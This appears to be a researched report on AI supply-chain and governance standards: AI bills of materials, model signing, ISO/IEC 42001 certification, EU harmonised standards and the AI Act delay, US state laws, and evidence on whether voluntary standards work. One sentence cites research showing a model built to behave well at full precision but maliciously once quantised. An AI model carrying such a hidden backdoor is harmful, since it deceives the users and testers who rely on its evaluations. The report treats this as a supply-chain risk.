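SPDX is still changing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists 76 relationship types in the first release candidate, up from 59. SPDX's *News & Announcements* warned in January that some features might change before the final version, which had not appeared by October. ISO's edition dates from 2021, before SPDX had an AI profile. National standards bodies began a 12-week vote on an edition based on version 3.0 on 16 March 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 5962*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS.

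### Government guidance

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials. There are 50 of them, in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 10 | Author, date, signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, flow of data between them |
| Models | 13 | Hash, training methods, lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, licence |
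| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Safeguards, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Robustness, uptime |

The guidance covers whole systems, including the filters around a model, while NIST's draft on documentation leaves whole systems out. Lineage includes any model used for distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's output. That would help someone trace traits passed on through synthetic data.

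The elements are voluntary. The working group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and must feed into tools that look for vulnerabilities. The group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may address autonomy through safety rules. No element specifically covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, though a linked model card might.

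CISA's guidance adds no elements for AI, but one of its general rules would help the hospital a lot. An author who leaves information out of a record should state whether it is unknown or withheld. Under NIST's documentation draft, a missing risk analysis could mean either. CISA also lets authors exclude files that aren't code. A developer could argue that this exception covers safetensors weights, which would leave the most important part of a model off the list.

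A bill of materials can also be signed, but CISA points out that a signature confirms only the document's source and integrity. Its accuracy and completeness need separate checks. Software can scan a program for unlisted code, but nobody has a reliable way to work out a model's full training data from its weights.

### Packaging models like other software

Companies already have systems for storing and distributing containers, bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after much of the open-source software for running containers, wants models to use the same systems. Under its ModelPack specification, each file in Brindle's folder becomes a separate layer, and a manifest lists the layers. The hospital can then store the model beside its other software, under the same access controls.

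Each layer has a hash, and the manifest's own hash precisely identifies the whole model. Brindle can move a label such as "latest" to new files at any time, but changing the files changes the hash. A hospital that has tested one version should therefore request it by that hash.

CNCF's *model spec* explains that ModelPack includes only part of a model's metadata and treats the files as "opaque binaries". It will therefore package a malicious pickle file just as it would a safe one. The container company Docker added support for the format, according to CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026). Docker still uses its own format by default, so users have to select ModelPack explicitly.

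### Fine-tuned, merged and quantised models

People who download Brindle-70B will often change it. Some will fine-tune it, and others will merge it with a related model, for example by averaging each pair of weights. Others will quantise it, which means storing the weights less precisely. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the model from 140 GB to 35 GB.

| Change | Brindle's signature | What the new record should add |
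|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | Doesn't cover the new weights | Base model and new data |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter, a small file of additions | Still valid for Brindle's own files | Base model, new data and the adapter's hash |
| Merging | Doesn't cover the new weights | All the parent models |
| Quantising | Doesn't cover the new weights | Base model and method |

Hashes can't show that two models are similar. A carefully quantised copy behaves almost like the original, but its hashes are as different as those of an unrelated model. The hospital therefore has to trust whoever made the copy, unless Brindle publishes and signs its own quantised version or someone else can repeat the quantisation and get identical files.

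Quantising can also make earlier test results misleading, even if the tests were thorough. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but maliciously once a user quantises it.

Under CISA's guidance, each new version should have its own bill of materials. But whoever makes the new version writes that bill, and someone who has stripped out Brindle's refusals may prefer not to mention Brindle. Signing stops them from passing off the result as Brindle's work, but it can't stop them from leaving Brindle out.

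Even honest developers have no agreed way to keep a model's records together. A GitHub user, ralphbean, asked in an open issue whether a model's signature should also cover its bill of materials and the record of how its developer built it. If the signature covers the bill, the developer has to sign the model again after correcting a mistake in it, but otherwise someone can remove the bill and the model will still pass the signature check.

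### Who signs models and publishes these records

In 2025 Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue, and IBM signed its Granite 4.0 models. People from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and Red Hat contributed to the OpenSSF format, according to Maruseac and colleagues, but that doesn't mean those companies sign their models with it.

Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads but doesn't require it. A signed upload shows which key holder made a change on the site, whereas an OpenSSF signature can travel with the model to other sites. No major hub appears to publish figures on how many of its models have signatures, or how many users check them. The number of users who check matters more, because a signature offers no protection unless someone checks it.

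Bills of materials are spreading mainly through software that generates them. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial catalogue that collects available details about each model and exports them in either format. In October 2026 SPDX announced Pitloom, a tool that extracts details from PyTorch, ONNX and safetensors files. Such tools make it easy to record a model's architecture, but they can't recover information that the developer never wrote down, which often includes details of the training data.

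## Why would anyone follow a standard that is voluntary?

Brindle doesn't have to sign its files, publish a bill of materials or fill in NIST's template. For a model it gives away, this work takes staff time and earns nothing directly. Yet companies follow many voluntary standards, some because their products would otherwise be useless, and others because a customer, insurer, court or regulator makes it expensive not to.

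### Compatibility, contracts and government purchases

Compatibility standards need no enforcement. If a developer published its model's weights in its own format, people would need that developer's software to load them, and most would pick another model. Developers don't have this incentive to follow safety standards, because a model loads just as easily without red-teaming.

A customer can require a company to follow a standard even when compatibility gives the company no reason to. If Brindle ignores a standard that the hospital wrote into its contract, the hospital can claim damages or leave. Companies already ask for evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and supplier reviews, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects. But someone who downloads Brindle-70B for free has no such contract. They have only the licence, and open licences usually disclaim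 all warranties.

Governments can do the same on a larger scale. The Pentagon's contracts require companies that handle certain sensitive information to meet NIST SP 800-171, the otherwise voluntary guideline that RAND built into its third security level. In the EU, however, a public buyer that names a standard must normally accept an equivalent, so a public hospital couldn't reject Brindle merely for proving the same thing in another way.

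### Insurers and courts

In the 1890s American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. AI insurers would like something similar. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla AI, argued in the Linux Foundation's announcement that AI systems become more insurable when people can assess them against "credible, shared criteria". Demand for separate cover may grow, since January 2026 gave US insurers standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

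Suppose an insurer thinks the hospital has a 2% chance each year of a €5 million claim over advice from Brindle's model. The expected cost is €100,000 a year. If following a standard reduced the chance to 1.5%, the expected cost would be €75,000, and the insurer could take up to €25,000 off the premium. But the insurer would need evidence of that reduction. Fire insurers had decades of fires to learn from, while no insurer appears to have published data showing that AI companies with a particular certificate have fewer claims.

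In a negligence case, a standard can be evidence of what a careful company would have done. If a patient sues Brindle over a wrong dose, whether Brindle followed the ISO/IEC documents on testing can count for or against it, but doesn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Following a weak AI standard would therefore give a company only limited protection, which is a reason to write a stronger one.

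If Brindle falsely advertises that it follows a standard, US regulators can treat the advertisement as deceptive, even though the standard is voluntary.

### Trade rules

Voluntary standards can constrain governments through the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is about to appear, unless that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Rules that follow the standard are presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily, and a member that challenges them has to rebut that presumption.

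The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. Peru, which sells a Pacific species, challenged this using an international food standard that allowed names like "Peruvian sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, and the EU had to change its law even though the standard was voluntary. This helps to explain why governments care who leads projects in SC 42. A definition that one country's experts get into an ISO text may later restrict how other countries regulate.

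Wide use alone doesn't make a document an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a labelling standard as international because the organisation behind it admitted new members only by invitation. The ruling creates an incentive to take a closed consortium's specification through ISO. The agreement covers goods, so its reach over AI is uncertain. It clearly applies to chips and robots, but a chatbot on a foreign server may count as a service, which comes under different rules. No country appears to have brought a WTO case over an AI standard so far.

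### Getting certified to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard that companies most often use to show customers how they manage risk. To get a certificate, Brindle would have to set up a management system roughly as follows:

1. It decides which activities the system covers, for example the development of Brindle-70B but not the spam filter.
2. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide staff and money.
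3. It sets criteria for acceptable risk and assesses its own risks against them. One risk would be that the model invents drug doses.
4. It assesses what the system could do to individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, has no equivalent step, since it is mainly about an organisation's own information.
5. It chooses controls and checks them against an annex, as under ISO/IEC 27001. This annex lists 38, on subjects such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and information for users.
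6. It runs the system, keeps records, audits itself, reports to management and corrects what goes wrong.

An outside auditor first reads the documents to see whether Brindle is ready, then returns to check whether staff do what the documents describe. Auditors work from samples. If Brindle's procedure requires two engineers to approve each release, the auditor might ask for the last five approvals and interview the people who signed them. Brindle must fix any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for certifiers, including knowledge of AI.

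For the risk of invented doses, the audit would answer some questions and leave others open.

| The auditor looks for | The auditor doesn't establish |
|---|---|
| A record that Brindle assessed the risk | How often the model invents a dose |
| A test plan and its results | Whether a better test would have found more errors |
| Signed approval of the release | Whether releasing the model was a good decision |
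| A working procedure for incidents | How many patients received bad advice that nobody reported |

As with ISO/IEC 27001, Brindle decides how much risk to accept. It could tolerate wrong doses in 5% of answers while its rival tolerated them in only 0.1%, and both could be certified. An auditor should challenge criteria that make no sense for the stated purpose, but the standard contains no maximum error rate.

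Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft also hold certificates, each for particular services. Amazon's first, received in November 2024, covered four services, including Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. The auditors examined how Amazon manages Bedrock, so a customer who uses another company's model there learns nothing from the certificate about how that company trained it.

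Other schemes assess the product more directly. Companies can, for instance, have an AI system assessed against ethical criteria through the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd*. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) divide the path from law to certificate into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. They put ISO/IEC 42001 in the standards layer, with other standards that set requirements, and find that standardized assessment procedures are among the things still missing. For example, a law can require a fairness assessment even though no one has specified how to do one.

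### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation to fill this gap. Appia plans to turn broad standards, mainly from ISO and IEC, into criteria an assessor can check. One set of specifications will cover the requirements for a system or process, and another will cover how to assess it.

Its 13 founding members include companies from most parts of the supply chain:

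| Role | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Models, platforms and chips | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Industrial and financial users | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Assessment and compliance | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insurance | Armilla AI |

The specifications will come in modules, so each company deals only with the part it controls and can pass its evidence to companies further along the supply chain. Suppose Brindle shows that it documented its training data properly. The firm that turns Brindle-70B into WardTalk could reuse that evidence and add its own about the doctors' letters, and the hospital could then concentrate on how its staff use the model. This would save a lot of repeated work if a hundred firms build on the same model.

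Changing a model can invalidate some of the evidence about it. Fine-tuning doesn't change where Brindle's original text came from, but Brindle's safety tests may no longer apply to WardTalk. Appia's specifications will have to state which changes make old evidence invalid. Otherwise a good result for the original model could be used as evidence that a dangerous model derived from it is safe.

Appia's members write the specifications, and the Appia Foundation plans an advisory board of academics, governments and civil society. An advisory board gives outsiders much less influence than a vote, and several founders sell the AI systems, assessments or insurance that the specifications would affect. But the specifications will be free to read, unlike most ISO standards. OpenAI would like Appia's specifications to include practices for the most advanced models, and its *Helping build shared standards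 for advanced AI* lists what reports on such models increasingly need to disclose, including which tools the tested model could use and how the testers tried to bring out its abilities.

So far Appia has published a white paper setting out its plan. It was still drafting its specifications after the launch, and none appears to have come out by early December 2026. Conformity with them will have no automatic legal effect. Nemko Digital, part of one of the founding members, describes conformity as "a technical result, not a legal status".

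### How the EU gives a standard legal effect

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Suppose Brindle builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 17 requires Brindle to have a quality management system. It could design its own and explain to the authorities why it is good enough, or follow a harmonised standard. If it followed the standard, the authorities would have to presume that it meets the duties the standard covers, though they could still rebut this with evidence.

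The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. It also covers only the subject of the standard, so a perfect quality management system would not create a presumption that Brindle's tool is accurate or that its training data are representative.

Some EU product laws also let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards assess its own product instead of paying an outside body. The EU confirmed in 2026 that this remains possible when the product contains high-risk AI. Self-assessment can save enough time and money that hardly any manufacturer would choose to do without the standards.

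The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which contains the documentation form described earlier, has a weaker legal effect, because following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### JTC 21 and its late standards

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two months earlier. In May 2023 it formally asked the two organisations for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025.

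The request came more than a year before the Act was final, so JTC 21 began work while the requirements could still change. It also couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious international standard. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard on quality management. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is useful preparation for a company but gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

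No standard was finished by the deadline. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. The measures allowed small groups of experts to finish the late drafts, and allowed a draft that passed its enquiry vote to be published without the usual final vote.

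EN 18286, the standard on quality management, came first. Its members approved it in a final vote, and CEN-CENELEC published it in July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists where the other drafts stood on 10 July:

| Subject | Draft | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Consultation until 16 July |
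| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation finished; comments under review before a new vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

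CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called the new standard harmonised on 30 July, but the standard had no legal effect until the Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal. That happened on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. A company that bought the standard in August had a clear guide to Article 17 but was not yet presumed to comply with it.

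### The Digital Omnibus

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes how the proposal tied the new start date to the standards. The duties would apply to systems such as Brindle's hiring tool six months after the Commission confirmed that standards, its own "common specifications" or guidelines were available. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, the delay would be twelve months. If the documents took too long, fixed dates would apply.

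Parliament and the member states dropped the link and kept the fixed dates as the start dates. They reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the final law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Old start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

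The postponement will have effects beyond those dates. If Brindle lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can generally keep selling that model of the tool afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This would give Brindle a reason to finish the tool before the duties apply and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

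### Were the missing standards to blame?

The lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which introduce the legal text, they also cite missing common specifications and guidance, and the late creation of national authorities. JTC 21 wasn't responsible for these other problems, because the Commission writes common specifications and guidance, and national governments set up the authorities.

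Industry also wanted more time. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reported, drawing on Reuters, that the Commission's proposal followed pushback from major technology firms. Their lobbying for a delay makes the official reason less convincing as a complete explanation. It doesn't prove that they caused the delay, though, and small firms with no lobbyists would also have struggled without standards.

On 2 August 2026, when the duties would have started, the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act, and several important drafts were in public consultation or had just finished it. Brindle would have had to guess what the authorities expected on bias or logging, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

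However, the Act never made its duties depend on standards. Companies could have complied by using and documenting their own methods, and most providers of stand-alone systems could have assessed their own compliance. This would have cost more, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same system differently.

The fixed dates also weaken the link between the duties and the standards. If the standards had been ready at the end of 2026, the Commission's original formula would have applied the duties to hiring tools from about July 2027, five months before the date lawmakers chose. For AI in products, the duties would have applied about seven months earlier. In return, companies now know when the duties will start. But if JTC 21 finishes early, the public will not benefit from the duties any sooner, and if it is late again, the duties will apply anyway unless lawmakers change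 the dates a second time.

The late standards are therefore a good explanation for why there was a delay, but a poor one for its full length. Nobody can say exactly how many of the 16 months the standards caused, because lawmakers gave several reasons and did not say how much each one counted. Lawmakers would have found it much harder to justify any postponement if JTC 21 had delivered on time.

### References in US state laws

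American states have used standards in milder ways. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train frontier models. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name or require any particular standard. But a company has to follow the practices it describes in its framework, and false or misleading statements about whether it does can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer writes in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, it has partly turned a voluntary standard into a legal duty.

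The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built with the intention of encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation itself, for instance through an internal review, but a company that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework is therefore not enough by itself, although people often describe the Act as protecting any company that follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Since the state must generally prove intent, a careful company would seldom need the defence. Its main effect is probably to give lawyers a reason to recommend NIST's framework.

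Colorado went furthest in giving companies a legal reason to follow voluntary standards, but later reversed course. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme, and it named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as reference points. A company that followed one of them and corrected a violation it had found could have used this as a defence. Legislators delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, drops the risk management duty and the defence based on these frameworks. It mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them ask for human review.

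| Law | What it does with standards | What a company gains by following one |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Relies on standards that the Commission cites | A presumption that it meets the duties covered |
| California, SB 53 | Requires large developers to explain how they use standards | No specific protection |
| Texas | Names NIST's profile or a similar framework | Part of a defence |
| Colorado, 2024 (replaced) | Named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Would have been part of a defence |

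Colorado's example shows the risk of buying a certificate mainly for its legal effect. A company that began work on ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 to prepare for the law would have lost the legal benefit before it could use it, though its customers might still value the certificate.

### Do private bodies end up making the law?

Critics object that references like these hand lawmaking to unelected organisations. The objection is strongest in Europe. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count most of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies, and the EU's highest court regards harmonised standards as part of EU law.

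The same campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). The group argued that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish who sat on JTC 21 and which interests they represented, and that the committee's minutes were not public. In November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps (European Ombudsman, 2026). She still asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

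Defenders of the system reply that elected legislators set the aims and committees only fill in technical detail, which they can revise as the technology changes. Legislators do keep some control. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or cite only part of it, and a member state can formally object. The Commission's citation also covers a particular edition, so if JTC 21 rewrites EN 18286, the new edition will have no special legal effect until the Commission cites it. Texas gave away more control over revisions, because its defence refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. NIST could change what a company has to do to use the defence without any vote in Texas. But NIST is a government agency, so the critics' point about private bodies doesn't apply to it.

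Companies may also ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance in another way. This is a realistic option for a large company with its own lawyers. A firm of Brindle's size would probably treat the standard as compulsory, because following it would cost less than arguing with regulators about an alternative.

The line between aims and technical detail is harder to defend. A format for logs is clearly a technical detail. But suppose Brindle's hiring tool shortlists 20 of every 100 male applicants and 14 of every 100 equally qualified female applicants, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Since 1978, US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. If JTC 21 put such a threshold in its standard on bias, a committee would be deciding how much inequality the law tolerates, and if it didn't, Brindle would decide. A legislature could avoid both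 by setting the limit itself and letting the standard specify how to measure the ratio, though a single limit might not suit hiring, lending and policing equally well.

This case does not support the claim that standards are easier to revise than laws. CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to get from the Commission's request to the first published standard, while Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed the amendment. Revising a finished standard may well be quicker than writing the first edition, but JTC 21 hasn't had to do it yet. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms meant to speed up European standardisation and give smaller companies more say. These aims can conflict. JTC 21 can already save time by skipping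 the final vote, but its national members then lose their last chance to reject the text.

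## Do voluntary standards change what organisations do?

Suppose a researcher finds that AI developers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, have fewer serious incidents than other developers. The work of getting certified may have made them safer (a treatment effect), or developers that were already careful may have been the ones that applied (a selection effect). A customer choosing a supplier may not mind which explanation is right, but a government deciding whether to promote the standard needs to know.

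### A useless standard that looks good

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, half are careful and have 2 serious incidents a year each, and half are careless and have 6 each. If most of the careful ones get certified and most of the careless ones don't, certified developers will average fewer incidents than uncertified ones, even though certification has changed nothing.

| | Careful developers | Careless developers | Average incidents |
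|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Not certified | 10 | 40 | 5.2 |

The certified developers have 46% fewer incidents, even though the standard had no effect. Selection can also make a useful standard look ineffective, if developers with bad records are the keenest to get a certificate.

It helps to measure both groups before and after certification. Suppose a different standard produces these averages:

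| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 2.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Not certified | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 |

The best estimate is that certification prevents 0.2 incidents a year. Incidents fell by 0.7 a year among certified developers, but they also fell by 0.5 among uncertified ones, so only the difference is attributed to certification. Economists call this method difference in differences. Comparing the two groups only after certification gives a much higher estimate of 2.6.

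This comparison assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without certification. If they would have improved by the same percentage, the certified group would have reached about 2.5 anyway, and the effect would be 0.4. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. They can also match each adopter with a non-adopter of similar size, industry and past performance, but they can't match on things they can't observe, such as how much the chief executive cares about safety.

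### Responsible Care

AI standards are too new for much research on their effects, but economists have studied older standards. The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but these set no limits on pollution. Using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress, and by the time of the first major study the association had not expelled any member for poor performance.

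King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tracked 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It used the emissions reports that US law requires, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

King and Lenox compared how fast firms improved rather than how much they polluted, because firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, which would have biased a comparison of pollution levels against the programme. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar facilities, but this result was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. That last test was weak because few firms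 joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Without a comparison group, the association could have presented the drop as a success for Responsible Care.

In 2013 Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001. But in a companion study they found that it cut accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

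### Three standards with outside auditors

Studies of certified management systems have been more encouraging. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined ISO 9001, a quality management standard. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced.

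| Standard | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 | About 3,700 US facilities; a statistical model of which ones join, used to adjust for selection | Certified facilities spent about 7% less time in breach of air pollution rules |
| ISO 9001 | Nearly 1,000 Californian companies, with adopters matched to similar non-adopters | Adopters were much more likely to survive and grew faster; injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not |
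| OHSAS 18001 | Certifiers' records linked to US government injury data, with a matched comparison group | Workplaces that sought certification were already safer, and then had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |

The OHSAS result is the most useful guide to how a safety certificate might work, because it shows both a selection effect (safer workplaces were more likely to get certified) and a treatment effect (certification made workplaces safer). A customer who knew only that a workplace was certified could reasonably expect it to be safer, but would overestimate the standard's effect by attributing the whole difference to it.

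ISO 9001 covers the quality of what a company sells. Its clearest effects were on the business, and it did little to reduce injuries, which it wasn't designed to prevent. ISO/IEC 42001 does cover risks to people outside the company, but its effects could also be strongest where customers notice them.

None of these studies randomly assigned companies to adopt a standard, so unobserved differences between companies may explain part of the results. Broad correlations, such as those across countries, are much weaker evidence. FictionTalk's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), which reads like a press release, reports on a study of 83 countries led by Canada's standards council. The study found that a 1% rise in certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. Countries that are moving from heavy industry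 to services, or tightening their environmental laws, might see both changes without either causing the other.

### Certificates without changes

Some organisations get certified without changing how they work. Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of their ISO 14001 work was ceremonial, with staff producing documents for auditors that had little to do with their daily work. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly improved their environmental performance, while those that did so superficially did not, a difference that an average across all certified facilities would not show.

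At Brindle, symbolic certification might mean that someone writes the new model's risk assessment the week before the audit, after the engineers have decided to release the model. The auditor would find a complete, signed assessment. The auditor would have to compare its date with the engineers' messages, or ask them what they changed because of it, to discover that it had no influence on the release.

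Inspection helps only if inspectors have reason to report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

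- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and the auditors were checking legal limits, not a voluntary standard. But Brindle would choose and pay its own certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, much as the Gujarati plants had done with their auditors. Accreditation provides some oversight of certifiers but doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

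### When standards have worked

Comparing Responsible Care with the later certified standards suggests that outside checks matter, and many people in the field have concluded the same. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, are evaluated impartially, and have a forum for revising their rules. Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing.

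Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents before it had outside audits, so audits are not strictly necessary. They matter most when doing the work properly costs a company money and mainly benefits other people. For example, a developer has its own reasons to protect its weights from theft, but less reason to look for personal details in its training data.

Oversight by a regulator also seems to help. Joseph Rees judged the US nuclear industry's self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident highly successful, and King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. The nuclear industry's institute twice passed its assessments of plants to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Short and Toffel (2010) studied US facilities that had promised to audit themselves under clean air law. The facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators often inspected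 them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor past records were the least likely to follow through, which is a serious limitation because their behaviour most needs to change.

### Do AI developers disclose more?

Evidence about the effects of AI standards can concern adoption, compliance or outcomes. Adoption means that an organisation says it uses a standard, for example by announcing that it respects robots.txt. Compliance means that it does what the standard requires, so its crawler stays away from the pages that robots.txt disallows. Outcomes are the effects on people, such as fewer authors finding their work in models against their wishes.

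The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, is the longest-running measurement of AI companies' own practices. It scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

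Companies changed less than the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 suggests. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators, making several stricter, and added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. The other nine averaged 49, so the new companies lowered the overall average by about 8 points. But some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had the third-highest score.

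Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency rather than to industry-wide incentives. If that is right, publishing a voluntary template won't make secretive companies transparent.

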